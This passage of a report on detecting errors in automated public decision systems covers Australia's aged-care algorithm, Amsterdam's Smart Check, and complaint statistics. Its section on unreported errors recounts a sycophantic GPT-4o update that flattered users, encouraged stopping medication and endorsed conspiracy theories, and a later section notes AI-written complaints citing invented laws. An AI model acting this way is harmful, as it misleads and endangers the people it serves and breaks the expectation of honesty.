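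The department's system went further than the one Taylor Fry had considered. A Senate inquiry heard that the government decided in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the assessors' power to override the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. HelloCare (2026) reports that providers and assessors repeatedly warned about the tool before November 2025.

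The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission from the official who oversees the aged-care system, explains why people with dementia may get too little funding. The algorithm initially gives most weight to whether a person can physically do things such as shower and dress. Someone with dementia may be physically able to do both but need supervision to do them safely. The algorithm can steer that person towards a lower funding level before it takes their cognition into account. The evidence that this happens often is thin, because the Inspector-General relies on media coverage and accounts that people brought to her office.

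Aged Care Insite also argues that errors compound across the tool's 11 clinical tests, each of which has its own error rate. If each test were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, there would be a 43% chance of at least one error among the 11. This figure overstates the problem, because assessors use only the tests a case calls for, and one wrong answer may not change the funding level. The argument is a good reason to measure the tool's actual error rate, but it is not a substitute for doing so.

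**Disagreement as misuse.** The department could look for possible errors in cases where a trained assessor who had met the person disagreed with the software, though either could be wrong. Guidance from October 2025 told assessors to accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support. If they used the override button anyway, the software would ask for a reason. According to papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, staff planned to monitor these overrides regularly to check whether assessors were complying with the guidance, and to work with assessment organisations on any that broke it.

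The same papers contain a prepared answer to the question of how anyone would know the algorithm was right. The answer was that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor and review it. But monitoring results can show only how many people are placed in each funding level, not how many are in the wrong one.

**What the reviews revealed.** People can ask the department to reconsider a decision. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 such requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Per month, that is about ten times as many. Publicity and the change of programme may explain part of the rise. The department had finalised 606 requests:

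| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not stated | 65 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions known to have been either confirmed or changed. Depending on what happened in the 65 unexplained cases, the share could be from 46% to 68%. People who ask for a review usually have a reason, so these percentages can't be applied to everyone the tool has assessed. They are still high enough to justify checking a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

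The 28-day deadline for requesting a review also hides errors. The Inspector-General of Aged Care cites a median of 347 days between applying and receiving ongoing services. The median wait for the assessment was only 25 days, so many people had to decide whether to challenge their funding months before they could find out whether it covered their care.

**Exposure without suspension.** The Integrated Assessment Tool was raised in Parliament on February 9, 2026. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care". The Ombudsman opened an investigation in mid-April, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In June the government changed the urgency rules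 to place anyone with motor neurone disease, which can progress quickly, directly in the most urgent group. The change fixed one visible failure but did not alter the funding algorithm.

The Ombudsman reported on October 26, a year after the internal email. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably and had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, one on explaining and publishing the rules behind automated decisions and one on having a body to audit them. The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on October 6, but it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce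 a result.

In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations predated both the current tool and the current law. The Ombudsman's investigators did not check whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. The error rate is therefore still unknown after a year of use, two official examinations and hundreds of reviews.

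The Ombudsman wants the law to let officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. A parliamentary committee made a similar recommendation in November, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The government has noted the Ombudsman's proposal and expects to open a narrower route for exceptional cases in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

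### Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its system before relying on it, as Taylor Fry had suggested for aged care. Caseworkers had been choosing which welfare applications to check more closely for mistakes or fraud, and the city wanted a model to make that choice. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the trial in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), written for *MIT Technology Review* with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

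The city trained Smart Check, a machine-learning model, on about 3,400 past investigations. It gave the model 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out nationality, gender and age. An early version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, because other facts can stand in for nationality. The developers narrowed the gap by giving some past cases more weight in training.

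In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on real applications for about three months. It flagged more people than before without finding more applications that needed investigating, and it did no better than the caseworkers. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city ended the project that year, after spending roughly half a million euros.

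Amsterdam could see all this because it knew how well caseworkers did the same job, and because it had already decided which groups to compare. The correction had worked on old data, so without a live trial the city would probably have launched the model believing it was fair.

Smart Check was also easier to monitor and stop than the other systems. When it flagged someone, an investigator looked into the case and soon had an answer. The city could end a short pilot without refunding anybody or finding new savings for its budget. It also faced outside opposition, because a council representing welfare recipients had objected to the project before the pilot began. The city deserves credit for looking for problems, but the pilot did not show whether it would have stopped a system on which several years' budgets depended.

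### Simple rules and learned models

Much of what these cases show about detecting errors also applies to learned models, although Robodebt and MiDAS contained none, the aged-care tool consists largely of written rules, and much of the harm in the Dutch case came from a legal interpretation. In each case, software or a fixed policy repeated the same kind of mistake across many people, the output looked like a normal decision, and the error could be found only by comparing that output with the right answer.

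But written rules are easier to check than learned models. A lawyer could find Robodebt's flaw by reading a description of the method, months before the first debt. Smart Check's bias reversed on live cases, which nobody could have predicted by reading its design. An organisation that uses a learned model has to measure outcomes to find the kinds of errors that a careful reader can sometimes find in a written rule. These scandals therefore make errors look easier to detect than they often will be.

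They also provide little evidence about drift, because the averaging was wrong from the first day. Alarms for sudden changes are better suited to catching the benefits agency's faulty update.

### How long each stage took

The dates below are approximate where the public record is vague. For the Dutch case they follow the Eindhoven families and the all-or-nothing rule.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Aged-care tool | Smart Check |
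|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong decisions | July 2015 | October 2013 | 2014 | From November 2025 | 2023 |
| First clear internal warning | December 2014 | No public date | March 2017 | Before launch | During the 2023 pilot |
| First complaints | 2016 | By early 2015 | 2014 | From November 2025 | Objections before the pilot |
| Public exposure | Late 2016 | April 2015 | August 2017 | By February 2026 | After the city had acted |
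| Suspension | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 | None by early December 2026 | 2023 |
| Repair | Refunds from 2020 | Review finished in August 2017 | Compensation from 2020 | Review route expected in January 2027 | Project dropped |
| First wrong decision to suspension | 52 months | 22 months | More than 5 years | 13 months so far | Less than a year |

Some of these delays came from missing information and others from information that people ignored. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the people in charge would have learned anything new from another measurement. In Michigan they probably would have, because re-deciding ten cases would have shown that the rise in fraud findings they welcomed was an emergency. The aged-care department still lacks an error rate, which it could get by checking a random sample of its decisions.

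Lawyers, a tribunal member and a compliance officer each identified the fault in Robodebt, and Palmen identified the one at the Dutch tax authority. None of them could stop the decisions, and the people who could had reasons not to. Better measurement does not help with this problem, but giving someone independent the power to suspend the system might.

Information can also be scattered. Each of the 132 aged-care decisions that reviewers changed is recorded in one person's file, where it looks like an isolated mistake. Someone has to compare the files to see whether the mistakes share a cause.

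Much of the harm from an error can occur after it is noticed but before it is corrected. Suppose the benefits agency's faulty update, with 60 extra wrongful refusals a day, followed Robodebt's timetable of 18 months until the newspapers noticed and 34 more until suspension. The agency would wrongly refuse about 95,000 extra people. Perfect alarms would prevent at most the first 33,000 of these refusals if managers still took 34 months to act. The other 62,000 would occur after the error was known.

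## Why complaints come late, and what they are good for

People complained about Robodebt and MiDAS long before either system stopped. But most errors never lead to a complaint that could help anyone find the cause. For that, six things have to happen:

1. The person notices that the decision is wrong.
2. They blame the organisation or its software, and not themselves.
3. They decide that complaining is worth the trouble.
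4. They find out how to complain, and do it in time.
5. Staff record the complaint under the right cause.
6. Someone counts it together with similar complaints.

People drop out at each of the first four steps. A claimant whose rejection letter says "income above the limit" may assume she misunderstood the limit. Another may find a job before the appeal form arrives, or worry about annoying the office that will decide his next claim. Staff lose complaints at the last two steps. If someone writes "you lost my payslips", a caseworker will probably file the letter under missing documents, even if the software received the payslips and misread them. If seven in ten errors get through each step, only about 12% get through all six.

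### How many complaints go missing

American health insurance provides some of the clearest figures. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health-policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. In 2024 insurers denied about 85 million claims for care from providers in their own networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about three in every thousand.

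The rate of three in a thousand understates how often wronged people complain, because many denials cost the patient nothing. The claim may have been a duplicate, for example, or the provider may have sent a new one that the insurer paid. KFF's 2023 survey better shows what people do about a problem they have noticed. One in ten insured adults who had trouble with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

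Many people do not know what they are entitled to. Only 40% of those surveyed believed they could take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. In 2024, patients whose insurers rejected their first appeal took the case to an outside reviewer only about 4% of the time.

Insurers reversed a little over a third of the denials that patients appealed. (KFF reports that they upheld 66%. The published totals give 63%, but they are incomplete because the government withholds counts below ten.) We can't tell from this how many of the 85 million denials were wrong. The number would be about 97,000 if the only mistakes were the ones insurers reversed on appeal, and about 30 million if denials that patients didn't appeal were wrong just as often as those they did. The figures cover decisions by both people and software, so they are evidence about how people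 respond to a refusal, not about the accuracy of AI.

Some groups complain much less than others. Eichler (2025), in *Call for overhaul of adult care complaints system*, reports that people who pay for their own care make up around 23% of care users in England but a disproportionately small share of those who complain to the ombudsman. They are unlikely to have less to complain about, since the ombudsman upheld 79% of the adult care complaints it investigated, though the figures do not rule this out. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, write that researchers have found similar differences in the problems residents report to city authorities. A neighbourhood may send few reports because its services are good or because its residents have given up reporting.

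### Errors that nobody complains about

Some errors lead to no complaint, or only a late one, because the people affected don't know about them. If an employer's advertising software never shows a job advert to women over 50, those women do not know there was a job to apply for. A patient whose scan the software wrongly marks as clear has no reason to object until symptoms appear. Other errors benefit the person who could report them. When a benefits agency pays someone too much, that person may not notice, or may keep quiet.

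A chatbot can also give a wrong answer that the user likes. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Dai, Raji and colleagues recount that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by April 29, about a week later.

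Complaints worked in this case because the fault was extreme, affected almost everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a crude count of how many people had seen the same thing. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing severe delusions that seemed to have developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts did not bring as quick a reversal, partly because the problem was harder to fix. The researchers also suspect that people read the posts as individual stories.

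A slightly sycophantic model would have been much harder to catch through complaints. Someone who gets a mildly flattering answer has little reason to complain and may rate it highly, so user ratings could make the fault look like an improvement. To find such errors, an organisation has to check answers that nobody has complained about.

### How long the benefits agency would wait

The benefits agency's faulty update causes 60 extra wrongful refusals a day. Suppose half of the people wrongly refused notice the mistake, and a fifth of those who notice complain, about 30 days after the refusal. That makes six extra complaints a day. Staff file 30% of them under "wrong refusal" and the rest under headings such as "missing documents" or "delay". So only 1.8 complaints a day are recorded as wrong refusals, equal to 3% of the extra errors.

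The "wrong refusal" heading already attracts 40 ordinary complaints a day. If complaints arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 6.3, the square root of 40, so nobody looking at one day's figures would notice another 1.8. The excess becomes visible only when the agency adds up many days. After *n* days the expected excess is 1.8 × *n*, while the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 40 × *n*, which grows more slowly. The excess reaches three standard deviations after:

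**days = 9 × ordinary complaints per day ÷ (extra complaints per day)²**

With the agency's numbers, this gives 111 days. Adding the 30 days before people complain brings the total to 141, by which time the agency has wrongly refused about 8,500 extra people. An alarm on the refusal rate would have detected the same fault in two days on average, after 120 extra wrongful refusals.

| What the agency counts | Ordinary complaints a day | Extra complaints a day | Days of counting | Days including the 30-day lag | Extra wrongful refusals by then |
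|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong refusal" heading, as staff file it now | 40 | 1.8 | 111 | 141 | about 8,500 |
| The same heading, with every complaint from the fault filed there | 40 | 6 | 10 | 40 | 2,400 |
| All complaints, whatever the heading | 100 | 6 | 25 | 55 | 3,300 |

Counting all six complaints cuts the 111 days to 10. The gain is this large because the formula squares the number of extra complaints, so losing 70% of them makes detection 11 times slower. If staff cannot sort complaints reliably, the agency does better to ignore the headings and count everything. Even if this adds 60 ordinary complaints a day, as assumed in the last row, detection is still more than four times as fast as with the current method.

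The 30-day lag remains however the agency counts complaints, and during it the agency wrongly refuses 1,800 extra people. The other numbers are optimistic because they assume that the agency starts adding up on the day the extra complaints begin, which it does not know. Complaints also tend to arrive in clusters, for example after a newspaper story, and this increases the standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation would quadruple every figure in the "days of counting" column. The delay would also grow if the fault mainly affected people who rarely complain. With three extra complaints a day instead of six, 10 days of counting would become 40.

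### Complaints written by AI

AI chatbots have made complaining easier because they can tell people which office to contact and write the letter for them. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 in 2024. The office believes part of the rise came from AI tools suggesting the Ombudsman to people who asked for help. A Welsh council's annual report also describes a rise in social-services complaints that people probably wrote with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*).

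The broadest collection of cases is in Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They searched 12 countries for surges in requests to government, including complaints, court claims and requests for information, and kept those that officials or a reputable outside source attributed to AI. Of the 2,288 services they considered, 84 qualified. Officials attributed the surge to AI in 58 of these. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

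Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these surges, some of which began before ChatGPT came out. There are often other possible explanations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million it received in 2024. According to Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, the bureau blamed credit-repair firms and social media influencers for abusing its complaint portal. AI probably played some part. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that AI had written or substantially altered 17.7% of complaints to the CFPB by August 2024. The same detection method wrongly flagged 1.5% of complaints from before ChatGPT's release.

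Complaints to England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman rose by 33% in 2025–26, to 27,625. Complaints about benefits and tax rose by 65%. The ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services* attributes the rise to a growing gap between what residents expect and what they get, and does not mention AI. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies and found a broad increase, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally studied AI's role. Rosenbaum calls the evidence circumstantial but thinks it would be surprising if AI had no effect.

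AI can make complaints better or worse. The Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* notes that AI tools help vulnerable people put a problem into words, which also helps the agency understand it. In *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026), New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman agrees, but warns that AI can make complaints overly complex, emphasise trivial details and add inaccurate or irrelevant information. Lipson's *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that laws and rulings invented by AI are increasingly delaying cases at Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service.

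More complaints could make faults either easier or harder to detect. If chatbots doubled both the agency's ordinary complaints and those caused by the fault, the 10 days of counting would fall to five, because complaints caused by the fault have a larger effect in the formula. If only the ordinary complaints doubled, the 10 days would become 20. The effect therefore depends on whether chatbots mainly help people the agency has wronged to complain or mainly encourage complaints from everyone else.

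A steady rise in complaints can also look like a software fault. If the agency's 40 ordinary complaints a day grew by a third over a year, as complaints to the English ombudsman did, the total would pass the three-standard-deviation limit after about 103 days, even if the software worked perfectly. The agency therefore needs a baseline that follows the trend, or a measure that depends less on the number of complaints.

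Making it harder to complain would reduce the workload but delay detection. In 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had responded by adding friction, such as restricting access. They argue that fees and in-person appointments would probably stop most surges, but that these measures especially deter poorer and less digitally literate people. If such a measure halved every kind of complaint at the benefits agency, the counting would take 20 days instead of 10, and the people who still complained would be less typical of those the agency had wronged.

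### Faults that users found before the tests did

Complaints can reveal faults that an organisation's own tests miss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published two detailed accounts of such cases. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers three changes to products that include Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

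| What went wrong | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5, 2025 | From September 4 | 30 |
| Stray characters, such as Thai script, appeared in English answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| The software that picks each next word sometimes dropped the likeliest one | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4 and 12, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
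| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers hurt the quality of the code | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

In early August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Anthropic's models, but the company could not tell these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The first bug initially misrouted 0.8% of requests to one model. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but engineers did not immediately connect the two.

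The company's evaluations, which score the model on set tasks, did not show what users were seeing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still finish a test task correctly. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

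Much the same happened in 2026. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. The company says it could identify and fix the faults because users sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples.

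One of the 2026 changes, lower default reasoning, was deliberate. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results but much faster answers. Users complained because they did not think the extra speed was worth it, so their feedback corrected a judgement about what they wanted. Another change, the instruction to write shorter answers, had shown no harm in several weeks of testing. When engineers investigated the complaints, they ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. A test that could detect the problem existed, but nobody had run it before the release.

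The benefits agency cannot expect the same help from its claimants. Programmers use the same tool for hours every day, so they notice when it changes, and they can compare experiences online. A claimant usually gets one decision and has nothing to compare it with. Even with such demanding users, Anthropic took about a month to fix the fault that took longest in each group.

### Recording complaints so that patterns show

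The agency loses more time to misfiling than to anything else in the calculation, so the complaint form is a good place to start. The form should ask for the decision's reference number, so that the software can add facts staff already hold, such as the type of benefit and the date. The claimant should then describe the problem in their own words. Staff can record what the claimant thinks happened separately from the actual cause, which can be entered as "not yet known" until they find it. Otherwise the payslip complaint stays under "missing documents" even after a reviewer discovers that the software misread the payslips.

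The count should also include people who report a problem by phone or to a caseworker. A link to the form in every refusal letter would help with the fourth step, finding out how to complain. Shortening the lag would save less time than filing complaints correctly, but it is still worthwhile. If claimants heard within a week that they could challenge a refusal, and complained after 15 days instead of 30, the fault would cause 900 fewer wrongful refusals before the agency recognised it.

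### Overturn rates

The overturn rate, the share of disputed decisions that reviewers reverse, can reveal a fault sooner than a count of complaints because a reviewer has looked at each case. Suppose the agency's reviewers normally reverse four of the 40 refusals that people dispute each day, or 10%. The faulty update adds six complaints a day, all of them justified, so reviewers now reverse 10 of 46, or 22%. This rise reaches three standard deviations after about 60 reviewed cases, little more than a day's worth, while the rise in the number of complaints takes ten days to do so.

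If each review takes two weeks, however, the agency learns of the fault from its overturn rate about 45 days after the update, compared with 40 days if it counted complaints. But a jump in the overturn rate is stronger evidence that something is wrong, and a surge in unjustified complaints does less to hide it. If chatbots doubled the number of unjustified complaints from 36 to 72 a day, the normal overturn rate would fall to 5%, and the fault would still raise it to 12%.

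Comparing overturn rates requires knowing which complaints each percentage is based on. Local Government Lawyer reports that the English ombudsman for councils and social care decided 22,006 complaints last year, investigated 4,335 of them and upheld 3,707. It therefore upheld 86% of the complaints it investigated, but 17% of all those it decided. If the ombudsman became stricter about which complaints to investigate, the first figure could rise without any council getting worse.

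There is some evidence that these rates reflect how well an organisation works. The Housing Ombudsman, which handles complaints about social landlords in England, cites an analysis by the data company Housemark showing that landlords with the best consumer grade have lower uphold rates. The comparison is partly circular, because the standards behind the grade include complaint handling. Overturn rates also fail to reveal errors when reviewers repeat the original mistake, as in the Dutch childcare cases.

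### Statistical tests on pooled complaints

Many complaint systems stop once each person has an answer. The CFPB, for example, passes complaints to the companies concerned, which have to respond. US health authorities, by contrast, continually check reports of vaccine side effects in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for problems that appear unusually often. Dai, Raji and colleagues call this second approach aggregated individual reporting. People report their experiences with a particular system, someone analyses the reports together as they arrive, and certain results trigger action. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public, mainstream example for AI.

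Outsiders can do this analysis only if they can see the complaints. Academic researchers have found worrying trends in the CFPB's public database, but the regulator announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing the text of complaints, which it considers one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). This makes it more important for organisations to pool the complaints they receive.

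*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for finding groups that make up a larger share of complaints than of the people the system handles. Suppose claimants with irregular earnings are 10% of the people the agency refuses. The test checks whether their share of complaints is more than some multiple of 10%. The multiple, written β, allows for some groups complaining more readily than others.

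One version of the test works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on the next complaint coming from that group. The odds are such that the bets make no money on average if the group's share is exactly β times its normal share, and lose money if it is smaller. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the group is over-represented. In symbols, each complaint multiplies the stake by:

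**1 + λ × (x − β × normal share)**

Here *x* is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, which a formula adjusts after each complaint. If the group is not over-represented, the chance of the stake ever growing 200-fold is at most 1 in 200. An agency that watches 20 groups and raises an alarm when any group's stake has grown 200-fold therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks. Ordinary significance tests do not give this guarantee, because checking them every day makes a false alarm increasingly likely.

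Dai, Gradu and colleagues applied the test to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. Taking the reports in the order they arrived, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. A faster version with only approximate guarantees would have flagged them after 34 reports, on February 22. In reality, doctors first noticed individual cases, and later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected group.

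The researchers had an advantage because they already knew that myocarditis was the side effect to look for. A real monitoring team would have to test many possible side effects at once, which requires a higher alarm limit for each. The researchers also had to estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

Suppose the faulty update at the benefits agency affects only claimants with irregular earnings. Their share of complaints rises from four in 40 to ten in 46, or 22%. With 20 groups, β at 1.5 and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the betting test would need at least about 330 complaints on average, or roughly a week's worth, which is somewhat quicker than the ten days of counting. The test uses facts about the claimant, so it works even if staff record the wrong cause for every complaint. A general rise in complaints would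 not set it off, as long as complaints from every group rose by the same proportion.

Inferring harm from this result requires an assumption about who complains. If a group files at most *b* times as many complaints per wrongful refusal as the average, and its share of complaints is at least β times its normal share, then its risk of a wrongful refusal is at least β ÷ *b* times the average. In an example from Dai, Gradu and colleagues, β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, so the group's risk is at least 40% above average. The agency cannot work out *b* from complaints alone, and would have to check decisions about people who did not complain.

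The test's main weakness is that it can miss groups that rarely complain. If a group is wrongly refused at twice the average rate but is half as likely to complain about it, its share of complaints will be normal and the test won't flag it. Organised campaigns can have the opposite effect, making a group look more harmed than it is. When the test does flag a group, the agency should pull a batch of that group's refusals, including ones nobody disputed, and have caseworkers decide them again.

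## Deciding before launch what to record and what counts as an error

Caseworkers who re-decide a batch of refusals can count the errors only if they agree on what makes a refusal wrong. The benefits agency should define this before launch. Afterwards, managers will know which definition makes the software look better, and information that nobody recorded when a decision was made may be gone.

### Listing and defining the errors

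The list should start from what can happen to a person, because some errors never appear as a decision. Suppose the agency also runs a chatbot that answers questions about who can claim. If it tells an eligible parent that she doesn't qualify, she never applies, and the claims data contain nothing about her. Another applicant might give up because the software keeps asking for a payslip he has already sent. His unfinished form looks the same as one left by someone who stopped because he found a job.

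| Error | Definition that staff can test | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | The claimant met every legal condition on the day of the decision | A refusal that looks like any other |
| Wrong amount | The payment is more than a tenth above or below the correct one | A payment, which an overpaid person may not question |
| Late decision | The agency has not decided within 14 days | A date |
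| Wrongly abandoned claim | An eligible person stopped after the software asked for something the agency already had or did not need | An unfinished form |
| False chatbot answer | The answer contradicts the published rules or omits a condition that matters to that user | A conversation, but no claim |
| Unequal error | One group's wrongful-refusal rate is more than 1.5 times the overall rate | Nothing in any single case |

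American unemployment insurance offers a model for the first definition. Each state investigates random samples of its denials under a federal programme described in the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Investigators verify the facts in the file, obtain missing information and do new fact-finding, according to *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) by NELP, a US workers' rights organisation. A denial can therefore be improper even if everything in the original file supported it. It still counts as improper even if a deadline has passed and the state can no longer change it.

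The programme also calculates an adjusted rate, which leaves out denials that the state was already correcting or that claimants had overturned on appeal. The unadjusted rate is the better measure of the software. If the benefits agency used only the adjusted rate, faster appeals would make the software look more accurate.

The American investigators judge denials against both the law and the state's written policies. A definition of error based on policy would have missed Robodebt's unlawful debts, which staff could raise while following the official method perfectly. The agency should define errors by the law alone, and a lawyer should check the policies against it.

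Staff should record the cause of an error separately from the type of error. If an employer reports the wrong wages, the software may apply every rule correctly and still refuse an eligible person. Staff should record this as a wrongful refusal and list the employer's report as the cause.

The definition also needs a denominator. The agency's 40 wrongful refusals a day are 2% of all decisions, 10% of refusals and, if everyone it pays is eligible, 2.4% of eligible claimants. People who quote different percentages without giving the denominator will appear to disagree about the same 40 refusals.

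### How long the truth takes

Staff can check a chatbot's answer against the published rules on the same day, but it can take much longer to learn whether other systems' decisions were correct. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period". For card fraud, it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. It can last years for insurance claims and medical predictions.

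How long a lender must wait to learn that a loan has gone bad depends partly on how it defines a bad loan. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied small loans in Spain from the online lender Monedo, which classed a loan as bad after at least three consecutive months of missed payments. A lender that relied on this measure alone could not notice a fault in its decision system for 90 days. By then, a fault that harmed 60 people a day would have harmed 5,400.

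The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes ground truth as often delayed, costly or unavailable. For the benefits agency, the main problem is cost. Eligibility depends on a claimant's present circumstances, so an experienced caseworker can usually establish it within days or weeks if the agency pays for the time.

### Proxies and how they mislead

Until the agency learns which decisions were wrong, it has to watch a proxy, a measure that usually moves with the error rate. One obvious choice, the daily refusal rate, can rise when nothing is wrong, for example if a news story prompts many ineligible people to apply. It can also stay level during a serious fault. If an update caused the system to refuse 60 more eligible people a day and pay 60 more ineligible ones, total daily refusals would remain at 400.

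Solozobov tested proxies on about 590,000 transactions, adding artificial drift and simulating waits of 30 to 180 days for the outcomes. A combination of proxies always detected the drift when the transactions changed, but failed when only the relationship between their features and fraud changed. The benefits agency would face this problem if a new law widened eligibility and nobody updated the software. The same people would apply and the software would refuse the same share of them, but more of the refusals would be wrong.

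A model's own confidence is another common proxy. If a model gives each of 1,000 decisions a 95% chance of being right, about 50 should be wrong. This works only while the stated confidence matches real accuracy. Drift can cause the two to differ, and the estimate then tends to be too optimistic.

Some organisations use a second AI system to produce substitute answers for checking the first. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a project in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and software compares them with an imaging system's predictions. Staff can then inspect the disagreements. The extracted diagnoses may also be wrong, so the hospital has to check both systems.

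A proxy can also measure the wrong thing from the start. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of using the cost of someone's health care to estimate their need for it. This underestimates the need of ill people who cannot get care, because their costs are low. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) analyses another problem, which is that even a real outcome can mislead if the decision influenced it. A patient whom the software correctly flags as high-risk may get treatment and stay well, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

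The agency should write beside each proxy which faults would leave it unchanged, and compare it with ground truth when that becomes available.

### When a refusal hides the outcome

A lender can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, even by paying a caseworker to investigate. This is the selective labels problem, in which an organisation's own decisions determine which outcomes it can observe.

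D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company on very small loans. When the model would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment records showed which was right. When the model would have approved someone whom the officer had refused, there were no repayment records to check. The lender can therefore count bad loans, which mostly hurt the lender, but not wrongful refusals, which mostly hurt applicants.

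The distortion can be large. When the lender Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, 66% of the loans went bad, compared with 39% of those it approved normally. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, testing a model only on accepted applicants predicted that about 1% of the loans it approved would go bad, but the true figure was 21%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a lending model's fairness as well as its accuracy.

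Approving some applicants at random gives the most direct evidence about people the system would refuse, but it is expensive. Monedo's random sample contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. Under the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume elsewhere in the study ($375 at 17.33% interest, with half recovered after a default), those extra bad loans would cost about $117,000, or $59 per random approval. Borrowers were harmed too, since about 1,300 of them fell at least three months behind. Random approvals are easier to defend when a mistaken approval does the applicant little harm, but refusing people at random would wrong them just to collect data.

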